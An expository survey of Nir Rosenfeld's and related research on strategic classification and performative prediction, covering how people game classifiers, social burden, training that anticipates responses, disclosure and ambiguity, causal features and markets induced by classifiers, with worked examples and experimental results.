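# Nir Rosenfeld's research on machine learning when people respond to predictions

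## The learning problem when people respond to a model

Nir Rosenfeld is an assistant professor of computer science at the Technion in Haifa, where he heads the Behavioral Machine Learning lab. According to the biography for his 2024 Harvard talk *Strategic Classification*, he studied computer science and psychology at the Hebrew University, earned his doctorate in computer science there, and was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard before joining the Technion. He studies machine learning that makes predictions about people, and what happens when those people act to get what they want from the prediction.

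Most of this work concerns classification. A classifier is a rule that takes measurements of a case, called features, and returns one of two answers, such as approve or deny. To train one, a developer collects past cases with known answers and searches for the rule with the highest accuracy, which is the share of those cases it gets right. This procedure assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the past ones, which is reasonable for photographs of cats. But a loan applicant can find out which features the bank uses and change them before applying.

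Rosenfeld (2024) builds the subject on this contrast in *Strategic ML*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). His slides go from a machine that labels cats to machines that make hiring, admissions and loan decisions, and they describe people as "inputs with agency". To model such an input, a developer has to state what people want, what they know and what they can do. The ICML abstract gives the working hypothesis as "users want things, and act to achieve them". Learning is difficult in this setting because what users do depends on the classifier, which the developer is still choosing.

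### Strategic classification

Rosenfeld's starting model is strategic classification, which means learning a classifier when people can change their features, with some effort or expense, to get the prediction they want. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; in print 2016) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a model trained on past pupils will give that number some weight. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that they count can buy books nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A school can't rely on keeping its rule secret, because the rule may leak and legislation sometimes requires disclosure. Hardt and colleagues therefore look for classifiers that stay accurate when everyone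 can see them.

The problem can be modeled as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers respond. The system, meaning the school, bank or platform that trains the classifier, moves first by publishing it. Each user then sees the classifier and decides whether to change their features. The system's payoff is the share of users it classifies correctly after they respond. A user's correct label is the one they had before responding, because changing features does not change the label, just as buying books does not make a child a better pupil. Moving first helps the system if it can predict how users will respond and choose its classifier accordingly.

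In the notation of Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, a user has features $x$ and a true label $y$, equal to +1 for a qualified user and −1 for an unqualified one. The classifier $h$ returns +1 to accept and −1 to reject. A cost function $c(x,x')$ says how much the user pays to change features $x$ into $x'$. The best response is the change that leaves the user best off after subtracting the cost:

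$$x^h = \arg\max_{x'} \; h(x') - \alpha\, c(x,x')$$

The parameter $\alpha > 0$ sets how heavily cost weighs against acceptance. Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so when cost is simply the distance moved, no user moves farther than $2/\alpha$. Users whom the classifier already accepts stay put. So do rejected users farther than $2/\alpha$ from the boundary of the accepted region, because reaching it would cost more than acceptance is worth. Rejected users closer than $2/\alpha$ move exactly to the boundary, since going farther would add cost without any gain. (A user at exactly $2/\alpha$ is indifferent; Hardt and colleagues assume that this user stays put.) The system aims for high strategic accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct after users have responded, or how often $h(x^h) = y$.

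### Two users and a threshold

In a simple example, two users stand on a line, the unqualified one at −1 and the qualified one at 1. The cost of moving equals the distance, with $\alpha = 1$, and acceptance brings a gain of 2, so a user will move at most 2. A developer who ignores how users respond would place the threshold at 0, halfway between them, and accept anyone at or above it. This rule makes no mistakes on the original data. After deployment, the unqualified user moves from −1 to 0, at a cost of 1, and the system wrongly accepts them.

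If the threshold is raised to 2, the unqualified user would have to move a distance of 3, which is too far, and so remains rejected. The qualified user moves from 1 to 2 and is accepted. Strategic accuracy is perfect, but only the qualified user bears the burden of moving.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave that payment a name. Social burden is the average cost that qualified users must pay to get a positive classification:

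$$\text{burden}(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big( \min_{x' :\, h(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; y = 1 \Big)$$

This measure includes the effort acceptance would require of qualified users who find that effort too great and give up. In the example, the measure rises from 0 to 1 as the threshold rises from 0 to 2.

| Threshold | Accuracy if nobody moves | What the users do | Strategic accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
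| 0 | 100% | The unqualified user moves to 0 and gets in | 50% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 50% | The qualified user moves to 1.1 and gets in | 100% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 50% | The qualified user moves to 2 and gets in | 100% | 1 |
| 3.5 | 50% | Nobody moves and nobody gets in | 50% | 2.5 |

A threshold of 2 does badly on the training data but well in deployment, and a threshold of 0 does the reverse. This follows from a rule for linear classifiers with distance costs. If the threshold is raised by $2/\alpha$ and everyone responds, the system accepts the same people it would have accepted at the old threshold had nobody moved. The best attainable accuracy is therefore the same with and without strategic users, as Hikri and Rosenfeld note. This comparison holds only between the best classifiers. Responses can raise the accuracy of a given classifier, as they do for the threshold of 2, although Hikri and Rosenfeld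 state that responses can only lower it.

Raising the threshold is still an incomplete remedy. The developer has to know the cost function, users have to share it, and qualified people bear a burden. Milli and colleagues prove that this burden is unavoidable under certain conditions. They assume that moving to features with a higher likelihood of being qualified always has a cost, which rises with the likelihood reached, while moving to a lower likelihood is free. Every classifier is then equivalent to a threshold on that likelihood. As the threshold rises from its ordinary optimum of one half, strategic accuracy climbs to a peak and then declines, while social burden never falls. Any gain in strategic accuracy over the ordinary optimum brings a higher burden. They also find that the extra burden can be greatest for groups that are already disadvantaged.

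Rosenfeld accepts the theorem but sees room for optimism when its assumptions don't hold, because many classifiers may be about equally accurate yet differ widely in how much they burden users. In the table, for example, thresholds of 1.1 and 2 are both perfectly accurate, but the second places ten times the burden on the qualified user. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the lower threshold.

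With two users, the best classifier can be found by inspection, but in general finding it is hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient and nearly optimal algorithm for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is a value attached to the new features minus a value attached to the old ones, or zero if the result is negative. The cost of buying more books is one example. In their experiments on review spam from a Brazilian social network, with modelled gaming, the algorithm beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. For general cost functions, they prove that even approximating the best strategic accuracy well is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a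 local optimum, unless the complexity classes P and PLS coincide. Practical work has therefore relied largely on linear classifiers and simple costs.

The model is also narrow in its assumptions. Rosenfeld lists thirteen, including that all users want the positive answer, that they know the classifier exactly, that they respond independently of one another, that changing features never changes the true label, and that the system cares only about accuracy. Several of these are false for loans or university places, where one applicant's success uses up money or a place that another wanted. Rosenfeld regards the model as a base to build on, and in much of his research he removes one or two of the assumptions and works out what changes.

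### Performative prediction

A model can alter its own data even when nobody adjusts their features to game it. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this case to introduce a broader framework, also called performative prediction, for learning when deploying a model changes the distribution of the data to which it applies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey with the same main title, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it was about.

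Ordinary learning assumes one fixed distribution $D$. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $D(\theta)$, the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$. Let the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measure how badly that model does on a data point $z$. There are now two different things one might mean by the best model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z;\theta) \qquad\quad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

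A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so a developer who deploys it, gathers fresh data and retrains gets the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the developer never finds evidence against the model in the data that come back, even if another model would have done better on the data it would have produced.

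A biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the gap between a stable model and the model with the lowest error. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The prediction changes the coin's bias, so the true probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. A stable model's prediction must match the probability that results from it, so $\theta = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, which gives $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. The expected squared error is $\tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is smallest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

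When $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and $X = +1$, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. Its forecast is further from the true probability, but its squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers the loss by fitting the outcomes, from steering, which lowers it by changing them. They connect steering with the power that a platform holds over its users.

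Strategic classification is the special case of performative prediction in which users' best responses generate $D(\theta)$. Perdomo and colleagues construct $D(\theta)$ by drawing a user $(x,y)$ from the original distribution and replacing $x$ with that user's best response to the classifier, while keeping $y$ the same. The performative optimum is then the classifier that the first mover should choose in the game of Hardt and colleagues. Performative prediction also covers problems in which the data change for other reasons. For example, *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) describes a lending model in which applicants' credit scores stay fixed, and the bank's threshold changes the data only because receiving a loan changes a person's chance of repaying.

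The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that strategic models specify what users want, whereas performative prediction, which is more general, assumes that the data shift smoothly as the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data shift by less than $\gamma/\beta$ per unit change in $\theta$, where $\gamma$ measures the curvature and $\beta$ the smoothness.

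The two users on the line violate that condition. If the threshold rises from just below 1 to just above it, the unqualified user stays at −1 instead of moving almost to 1. Suppose the developer retrains by placing the threshold midway between the two users as they now appear. Starting from 0, the threshold moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The unqualified user moves up to it each time, so strategic accuracy stays at 50%. Starting from the good threshold of 2 doesn't help, because the users then appear at −1 and 2, and the first retraining puts the threshold back at 0.5. In their credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues avoid such jumps by letting users benefit from every small improvement in score, so that everyone shifts a little.

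Rosenfeld grants that retraining has advantages, since it requires neither data untouched by gaming nor advance knowledge of how users respond. But he calls each deployment a social "experiment" that is reasonable in some settings and very much not in others. His own work mostly tries to anticipate how people will respond before the system is used on anyone.

Rosenfeld argues that developers should model users as agents during training, using objectives that account for their responses, such as a "strategic hinge" loss. He also argues that a deployed model changes the world it predicts, and can affect market prices and the make-up of the population that uses the system. Finally, he argues that accuracy should serve social welfare, which Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) define in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* as the average benefit to users, with weights that a policymaker chooses.

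## Training a classifier that anticipates its users

If a developer can predict how users will respond to any given classifier, training can take those responses into account. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, do this with gradient methods, which train most modern models by repeatedly adjusting the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. Their objective scores each user in the training data at the features that user would move to:

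$$\min_h \; \sum_{i} \ell\big(x_i^{h},\, y_i;\, h\big)$$

The classifier $h$ matters twice here, because it determines where users go and then how the system labels them once they get there.

Gradient methods work poorly on this objective because a user is either accepted or rejected. A slight change in the classifier may have no effect on a user, or it may suddenly make a long move worthwhile. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the jump from −1 to +1 with a smooth S-shaped curve. An optimization solver finds each user's approximate best response and calculates how that response would shift if the classifier changed slightly. The developer can then calculate how each parameter affects the loss through the users' moves.

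Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the method on the same spam data that Hardt and colleagues had used. A classifier trained without accounting for users' responses was right 81% of the time when users didn't respond and about 54% of the time when they did, on data where guessing gives 50%. Accounting for the responses in training restored accuracy to about 80% for most of the cost functions tried. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69% at best, because the costs in the test weren't quite the kind it was designed for. Levanon and Rosenfeld simulated the spammers with essentially the same response formula that they used in training, so the result is evidence that the optimization works, but it doesn't test whether the formula matches how real spammers behave.

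### The strategic hinge loss

A later method avoids computing the response. A linear classifier gives each user a score, $w \cdot x + b$, and accepts those who score zero or more. The standard hinge loss, $\max\{0,\, 1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\}$, penalizes wrong answers and right answers that are too close to the boundary. Hikri and Rosenfeld explain that if a developer applies this loss to users after they have moved, everyone who moved is exactly on the boundary, with a score of 0 and a loss of 1. If the developer shifts the boundary slightly, those users stop on the new one and their loss is still 1, so the gradient carries no information about them.

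For the two users at −1 and 1, the loss is the same for a classifier with 50% strategic accuracy as for a perfect one. At a threshold of 0, which gives 50% accuracy, the unqualified user moves to the boundary and contributes a loss of 1, while the qualified user contributes nothing. At a threshold of 2, which gives perfect accuracy, the qualified user is the one on the boundary, and the total is again 1. Between 0 and 1 the total rises with the threshold, so a gradient method starting there would move the threshold toward 0.

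Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, solve this by measuring users where they start and comparing them with the line that separates those who will end up accepted from those who won't. This gives the strategic hinge loss:

$$\max\big\{0,\; 1 - y\,(w \cdot x + b + \tfrac{2}{\alpha}\lVert w\rVert)\big\}$$

The added term is the farthest any user will move, $2/\alpha$, multiplied by the length of $w$ to convert it into score points. For the unqualified user, with $w = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and a threshold of $t$ (so $b = -t$), the loss is $2 - t$, which falls steadily until it reaches zero at a threshold of 2, as a gradient method requires. The qualified user's loss is zero up to a threshold of 2 and rises after that. With $w$ held at 1, training therefore settles on a threshold of exactly 2.

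A threshold of 2 leaves more room for error about costs than the less burdensome threshold of 1.1. It classifies both users correctly as long as the farthest anyone will move is more than 1 and no more than 3, whereas the threshold of 1.1 accepts the unqualified user once that distance exceeds 2.1.

In simulations, Levanon and Rosenfeld found that the strategic hinge needed fewer training examples than the ordinary hinge applied to moved users. On harder data, the ordinary hinge never reached the best accuracy, no matter how many examples it had. But the strategic hinge isn't always convex, so a gradient method can still get stuck at a classifier that isn't the best.

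### Other aims, unknown costs and curved boundaries

The same 2022 paper drops the assumption that everybody wants a positive answer. Each user wants a particular label $z$, either +1 or −1, and the only change to the loss is that the added term is multiplied by $z$. Setting $z = 1$ for everyone gives back the usual model, and $z = -y$ describes an adversary who wants the classifier to be wrong. Users may also want it to be right, as people do when a shop recommends clothes to them. Levanon and Rosenfeld simulated such users with real ratings of 300 coats by 290 people. Each simulated user adjusted their profile until the system's predictions fitted coats they had already rated. These adjustments give the system useful information, and with 24 past ratings per user, training with a strategic loss improved accuracy by up to 6.4% over the standard hinge loss.

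Costs are harder to handle because a developer rarely knows them. The 2021 paper proposes listing the plausible cost functions and choosing the classifier that does best under the worst of them. In a synthetic test where the developer's estimate was four times the true cost, relying on the estimate gave 74% accuracy, the worst-case method gave 91%, and knowing the true cost gave nearly 100%. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024), by Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld, addresses the same problem for a developer who can deploy only once.

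*Strategic Classification with Non-linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies non-linear classifiers, where strategic users can lower the best attainable accuracy. This doesn't happen when the classifier is linear and the cost of moving is a distance. Suppose a qualified user stands at 0, unqualified users stand at −1 and 1, and each will move a distance of up to 2 to be accepted. If nobody moved, a rule that accepts only points near 0 would be perfect. But any point the qualified user can reach is also reachable by at least one unqualified user, so any rule that accepts the qualified user also accepts an unqualified one. Every rule therefore misclassifies at least one of the three users, and the best accuracy when users can move is two thirds.

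How much data a developer needs depends partly on the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If this dimension is finite, enough data will lead to a nearly optimal classifier in the family. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, which Rosenfeld co-wrote, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) extend this guarantee to labels assigned after users respond, provided that the developer knows how they respond. They cite a result that for linear classifiers on $d$ features the dimension is at most $d+1$, the same as without strategic users, if a given change costs everyone the same. If the cost varies from person to person, the dimension may be infinite.

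### How much of the classifier to disclose

The methods so far assume that users know the classifier, but a bank may well expect to do better by hiding it. Ghalme and colleagues study a firm that trains a classifier to stay accurate when users know it and respond to it, then keeps it secret. Users guess the rule from examples, such as friends' applications and their outcomes, and respond to their guess. The price of opacity is the classifier's error rate when secret minus its error rate when public.

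Even a good guess at the threshold can get a user rejected, because users who move aim for the boundary itself. If the threshold is 2 and the qualified user believes it is 1.9, they move to 1.9 at a cost of 0.9, and the system rejects them. This error of 0.1 cuts strategic accuracy from 100% to 50%.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy changes outcomes only for people whom the public classifier would accept and the secret one rejects. Rejecting the qualified people in this group adds errors, while rejecting the unqualified ones corrects errors the public classifier would make. Secrecy therefore helps the firm if most of the group is unqualified. But the unqualified people's share of the population can't exceed the public classifier's error rate, so secrecy must reduce accuracy whenever the whole group's share is more than twice that rate.

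To estimate the effect, they used 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper, with the platform's own risk scores as the true labels, and simulated the applicants' responses. Secrecy reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few examples, and by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule turned down roughly half of the qualified applicants whom a public rule would have accepted. Prosper also had a social network, and the researchers traced what individuals would have learned from their contacts there. One applicant would have been approved on her real features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so in the simulation she changed her application and was refused too.

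Between secrecy and full disclosure, there is the option of telling users part of the truth. Hikri and Rosenfeld let the system publish an ambiguity set $\Gamma$, a list or range of possible classifiers that must include the one it will use. They give the example of a firm announcing that its interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not which. They assume that users are cautious and judge each possible move by the least favorable classifier in the set:

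$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \min_{h \in \Gamma}\, h(x') - \alpha\, c(x,x')$$

A user then moves only to reach the region that every classifier in the set accepts, and only if that region is no farther than $2/\alpha$. In the two-user example, suppose the system announces that the threshold will be either 0 or 3.5 and uses 0. Moving to 3.5 isn't worthwhile for either user, so both stay where they are, and the threshold of 0 separates them perfectly. This depends on the users' caution. An unqualified user who thought the threshold was more likely to be 0 than 3.5 would move to 0 and be accepted, because the expected gain would exceed the 1 unit of utility lost by moving.

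With several features, ambiguity can raise accuracy above what any linear classifier achieves when nobody moves. The region that several linear classifiers all accept has corners, so the line between users who can reach it and users who can't may bend, even though the classifier in use is straight. Hikri and Rosenfeld tested this on synthetic data that no single straight line could separate:

| Training method | Strategic accuracy |
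|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ignoring responses | 62.9% |
| Strategic hinge, one disclosed classifier | 88.4% |
| Two possible classifiers | 94.5% |
| Three possible classifiers | 99.2% |

Announcing a range of thresholds while fixing the weights has the same effect as changing the users' costs, and can't raise the best attainable accuracy. The developer also has to train the ambiguity and the classifier together. On US census employment data, again with simulated responses, accuracy generally rose as the permitted range of weights widened, then leveled off. When Hikri and Rosenfeld instead trained a classifier for full disclosure and replaced its weights with ranges afterward, accuracy soon fell to 50%.

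The effects on users are mixed. Adding a classifier to a given set can never make guaranteed acceptance easier, and some people will spend effort satisfying a classifier that the system never meant to use. But a system that can choose a better set may need to require less of qualified users. In one simulation, social burden first fell as the number of possible classifiers grew from one, then rose moderately. This gives a regulator a reason to limit ambiguity without banning it, for example by capping the number of classifiers or the range of each weight. With no limit, a system could publish a classifier together with its exact opposite, and users would learn nothing about how to qualify.

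### Whether people respond as the model assumes

All of these methods need a model of how people respond, and the usual one is the best response. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue that this is a poor basis for strategic classification. If everyone best-responded to a known cutoff, the data would show a cluster of people exactly at the cutoff and a gap just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show neither, although 620 was a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp have no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, which is where fake reviews would help a restaurant most.

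The credit example is weaker than it looks because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders use other information and different cutoffs. Their third example is more informative. Scores on New York's high school exit exams jumped at the pass marks because teachers were raising scores that fell just short. The jumps disappeared after a 2012 grading reform, though students still had a strong incentive to pass. The teachers had known the cutoff and controlled the scores directly, while most applicants for loans or jobs know the cutoff less exactly and have less precise control over their scores.

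Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that assuming perfect best responses affects the conclusions. If even a small random share of users doesn't respond, the stable classifiers that retraining is meant to reach may not exist. Within a broad class of response models, the assumption also leads to the optimal classifier with the highest social burden, because the system sets its threshold for users who respond without error. In the model they propose, each user best-responds to a version of the classifier with small random errors, and the best threshold is lower.

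Levanon and Rosenfeld gave a partial answer in their 2022 paper, where they treat this noisy response as a special case of their own model, with the error as private information that the user holds. However, their training method assumes that the developer has data on this private information, and they concede that such errors are more reasonably treated as unknown. Their experiments also can't settle how people behave, because Rosenfeld and his co-authors simulated the users' responses in all four of the experimental papers above, including those that used real loan, rating and census data.

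*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Nairobi, Kenya. The researchers gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders there do to set credit limits. In the first stage, the researchers offered randomly chosen payments for particular behaviors, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, and estimated the cost function from how much people changed their behavior. Participants found it easier to send more texts, for instance, than to receive more calls.

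In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some faced a standard prediction rule and others a rule trained to anticipate manipulation. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the exact formula and a calculator with sliders (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). Disclosing the formula worsened the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and of the rules that anticipated manipulation by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The rules that anticipated manipulation were also more accurate on average.

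The Kenya experiment is good evidence that anticipating users can work outside a simulation, but it doesn't show that people best-respond to a threshold. Payments mostly rose a little with each extra call or text, so nobody had a sharp boundary to aim for. The researchers had also measured the costs of manipulation instead of assuming them. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the experiment, some people put effort into changing their behavior in the wrong direction.

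Measuring costs by experiment is expensive, so the appendix explores whether a survey of hypothetical questions could replace it. Under the researchers' own model, a disclosed rule for predicting income would have a typical error of $3.88 with standard training, $3.64 with costs from the survey and $3.59 with costs from the experiment. For predicting intelligence, using either set of costs made little difference.

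A classifier trained with a wrong model of how users respond can be less accurate than one trained to ignore their responses. In one of Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2021 simulations, users could move only along a certain curve. A classifier trained on the wrong assumption that they could move freely reached 52% accuracy, while one that ignored responses reached 89%. When training included learning the curve from the data, accuracy rose to 98%.

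Another option is to do without a response model. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) uses the fact that the developer knows the loss function, even if users' behavior is unknown. With data collected under the current model, the developer can calculate how a nearby model would perform if people stayed as they are. To estimate how people would react, the developer deploys slightly altered models, changing one parameter at a time, and then takes a limited step in the direction that looks best. If the loss falls about as much as predicted, the developer keeps the new model. Otherwise, the developer goes back and tries a smaller step.

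Du and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, this procedure gets close to a point where no small change to the model would help much, though a very different model may be better. In their experiments, methods that model how people respond could work with less data when that model was accurate, and the new procedure still worked when it wasn't. But the procedure needs eleven extra deployments per step for a classifier with ten parameters. Rosenfeld objects to retraining because each deployment is an experiment on the people it affects, and that objection is stronger here, since most of these deployments serve only to measure reactions. The Kenyan study also experimented on people, but they had agreed to take part, and only a week's bonus was at stake, not a loan.

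## How a deployed model changes outcomes, prices and its own users

The training methods above anticipate how users will change their features, but they treat everything else as fixed. They assume that a user's true label stays the same after the user responds, that the cost function doesn't depend on the classifier, and that the same people use the system whatever rule it applies. In other work, Rosenfeld and his co-authors treat deploying a prediction model as an intervention, so a developer has to consider its effects on outcomes, prices and the population of users to know how accurate it will be.

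### When changing a feature changes the outcome

Buying books doesn't make a child a better pupil, but studying may. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, therefore divide features into causal ones, which affect the label, and correlative ones, which don't. Correlative features still help prediction because they carry information about a hidden cause, $u$. If a user's causal features move from $x_c$ to $x_c^h$, the label becomes

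$$y^h = h^*(x_c^h,\, u)$$

where $h^*$ is the true relationship between causes and outcome. The developer now wants predictions that match this new label.

The result changes if the feature for the two users at −1 and 1 is skill, and anyone with a skill of 0 or more is qualified. With a threshold of 0, the user at −1 studies until they reach 0, and the system rightly accepts them. Strategic accuracy is 100%, whereas it was 50% when the same move was only gaming. A threshold of 2 also gives 100% accuracy, but it leaves the user at −1 unqualified and makes the user at 1, who was already qualified, study more.

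When users change correlative features, they keep their old labels, so the people who now have a given set of features differ from those who had it before. A developer can correct for this if they know the original data and how hard it is for users to change their features. When users change causal features, and these are independent of $u$, the chance of a positive label for any given set of features stays the same. But users may move to combinations of features for which the developer has few past cases.

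Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method estimates $h^*$ from data and uses the estimate to train the classifier. It retrains over ten rounds, adding data from people who responded to earlier classifiers. One version steers users toward features where data are scarce in order to improve the estimate. This too is an experiment on people, who end up worse off if the change doesn't help them.

On card fraud data with simulated responses and outcomes, accuracy was 66.7% with ordinary training, 78.4% with the strategic hinge and 87.8% with the version that includes steering. With steering, a net total of about 12% of users went from unqualified to qualified, against less than 1% with the other two methods. But average welfare was −0.65, compared with 0.25 under ordinary training. Horowitz and Rosenfeld define welfare as the benefit from the prediction minus the cost of moving, which doesn't include any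 value from the improvement itself.

Outcomes can also change for the worse. In a test on spam data, Horowitz and Rosenfeld altered one causal feature so that some of it helped but too much did harm. The strategic hinge led 7.2% of users to change their label from positive to negative. Its accuracy was 84.0%, while a developer who assumed labels were fixed would have expected 91.2%. The causal method reached 92.7%. It needs a list of the causal features, but its accuracy fell only slowly as the researchers added errors to that list.

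*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), which Rosenfeld co-wrote, examines when a developer should rely on causal features alone. Suppose borrowers repay if their income plus family support is at least 2. Support is either 0 or 1, and the bank can't see it. Borrowers with an income of 2 or more always repay, those with an income below 1 never do, and those in between repay only if they have support.

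If the bank sets its threshold at an income of 2, and applicants are willing to raise their income by more than 1, everyone in the uncertain range moves up to 2 and repays. Those who stay below 2 would have defaulted, so the bank makes no mistakes, no matter how much more effort applicants are willing to make. If the bank also considered education, and education predicted repayment only because it reflects family background, some applicants could get a diploma, receive the loan and default.

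Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where the uncertain range is bounded and users can change their features enough to cross it. They list both conditions as limitations. If the range is unbounded, a classifier's loss after people respond is still bounded when it uses only causal features, but not when it also uses correlative ones. Including correlative features may still work better if people change them little.

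The same paper qualifies the finding of Milli and colleagues that strategic classification burdens users, which assumed fixed labels. Let approval be worth $\delta$ to a user, and let $\delta_2$ be the loss to a user who gets approval and then fails, such as a borrower who loses a home. When a bank starts to anticipate responses, users gain on average if

$$\delta_2 > \frac{C + \delta\,(L + R)}{I + R}$$

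Here $C$ is the users' extra cost, and $I$ is the share of users who switch from gaming to real improvement. $R$ is the share whom the bank now refuses but who would have gained approval by gaming and then failed. $L$ is the share who lose an approval but would have succeeded.

For example, suppose approval is worth 1. Out of every 100 users, 20 switch to real improvement, the bank refuses 10 who would have failed, and nobody loses a deserved approval. If the extra costs come to 6, users lose 16 in total, 10 of it from lost approvals, and 30 of them (the 20 who improve and the 10 who are refused) avoid a failure. Users benefit overall if each failure costs more than 16/30, or about 0.53, so they can benefit even when a failure costs less than an approval is worth. Góis and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the bank's change of approach leaves users worse off if they care only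 about being approved.

### Prices that follow the classifier

When universities use SAT scores to choose students, applicants pay for preparation courses, and the price of a course may depend on how much the scores count. Strategic classification usually takes the cost of changing a feature as given, but *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri and colleagues, 2025) models a classifier that creates demand for features, which users then buy from sellers.

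Each feature has a single seller, who can supply any amount. One unit of feature $i$ costs $p_i$ and adds $w_i$ to the user's score, so each point of score costs $p_i/w_i$. A rejected user needs a certain number of points and doesn't care which features provide them, so they buy only where this ratio is lowest. A seller with a higher ratio sells nothing. In equilibrium, all the ratios are therefore equal, and prices are proportional to the classifier's weights:

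$$p^* = \rho^* w$$

If a university gives test scores twice the weight of essays, a unit of test preparation costs twice as much as a unit of essay coaching.

This leaves the overall price level, $\rho^*$, undetermined. Sellers with no production costs would normally undercut one another until prices collapsed, but Sommer and colleagues assume that sellers look ahead and coordinate on the level that maximizes their total revenue, in effect acting as a cartel.

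Suppose three rejected users need 1, 2 and 4 units to be accepted, and each has a budget of 4. The highest prices per unit they can afford are 4, 2 and 1, respectively. Sellers need to consider only these three prices. If a price falls between two of them, raising it to the higher one brings in more money because the same users still buy the same amounts.

| Price per unit | Users who buy | Units sold | Revenue |
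|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | First | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | First and second | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | All three | 7 | 7 |

The sellers choose a price of 1, and all three users cross the boundary. If the third user's budget falls to 2, the sellers would have to lower the price to 0.5 to include them, and would earn only 3.5. The best price is then 2, which the third user can't afford.

Prices also weaken the usual remedy of raising the threshold. Suppose all three budgets are 4 again and the system raises the threshold by one unit, so the users need 2, 3 and 5 units. At a fixed price of 1, the third user could no longer afford to cross. But in this market the sellers cut the price to 0.8 and sell 10 units for a total of 8, so everyone still crosses.

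In Sommer and colleagues' simulations with equal budgets, more than 95% of rejected users crossed the decision boundary under most of the demand patterns they tried. A good classifier mostly rejects unqualified people, so most of the users who crossed were unqualified, and accuracy could fall to about 50% once the market formed.

Unequal budgets can restore accuracy, but only if qualified users have the larger budgets. In one simulation, qualified users had a budget of 5 and unqualified users a budget of 1. A classifier that used an informative feature reached at most 29% accuracy, because it couldn't stop most of the unqualified users from paying for a positive classification. A classifier that used a feature unrelated to qualification reached 96%, because the market priced out users with small budgets, so the classifier was in effect testing for wealth. Sommer and colleagues conclude that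 learning tends to favor users with larger budgets.

They also tested the method on US census data, with capital gains as people's budgets and a simulated market. Accuracy rose for every training method as the ratio of the largest budget to the smallest grew. When the largest budget was at least 16 times the smallest, training that anticipated price changes did better than a strategic method that assumed fixed prices, but it did worse when the ratio was eight or less.

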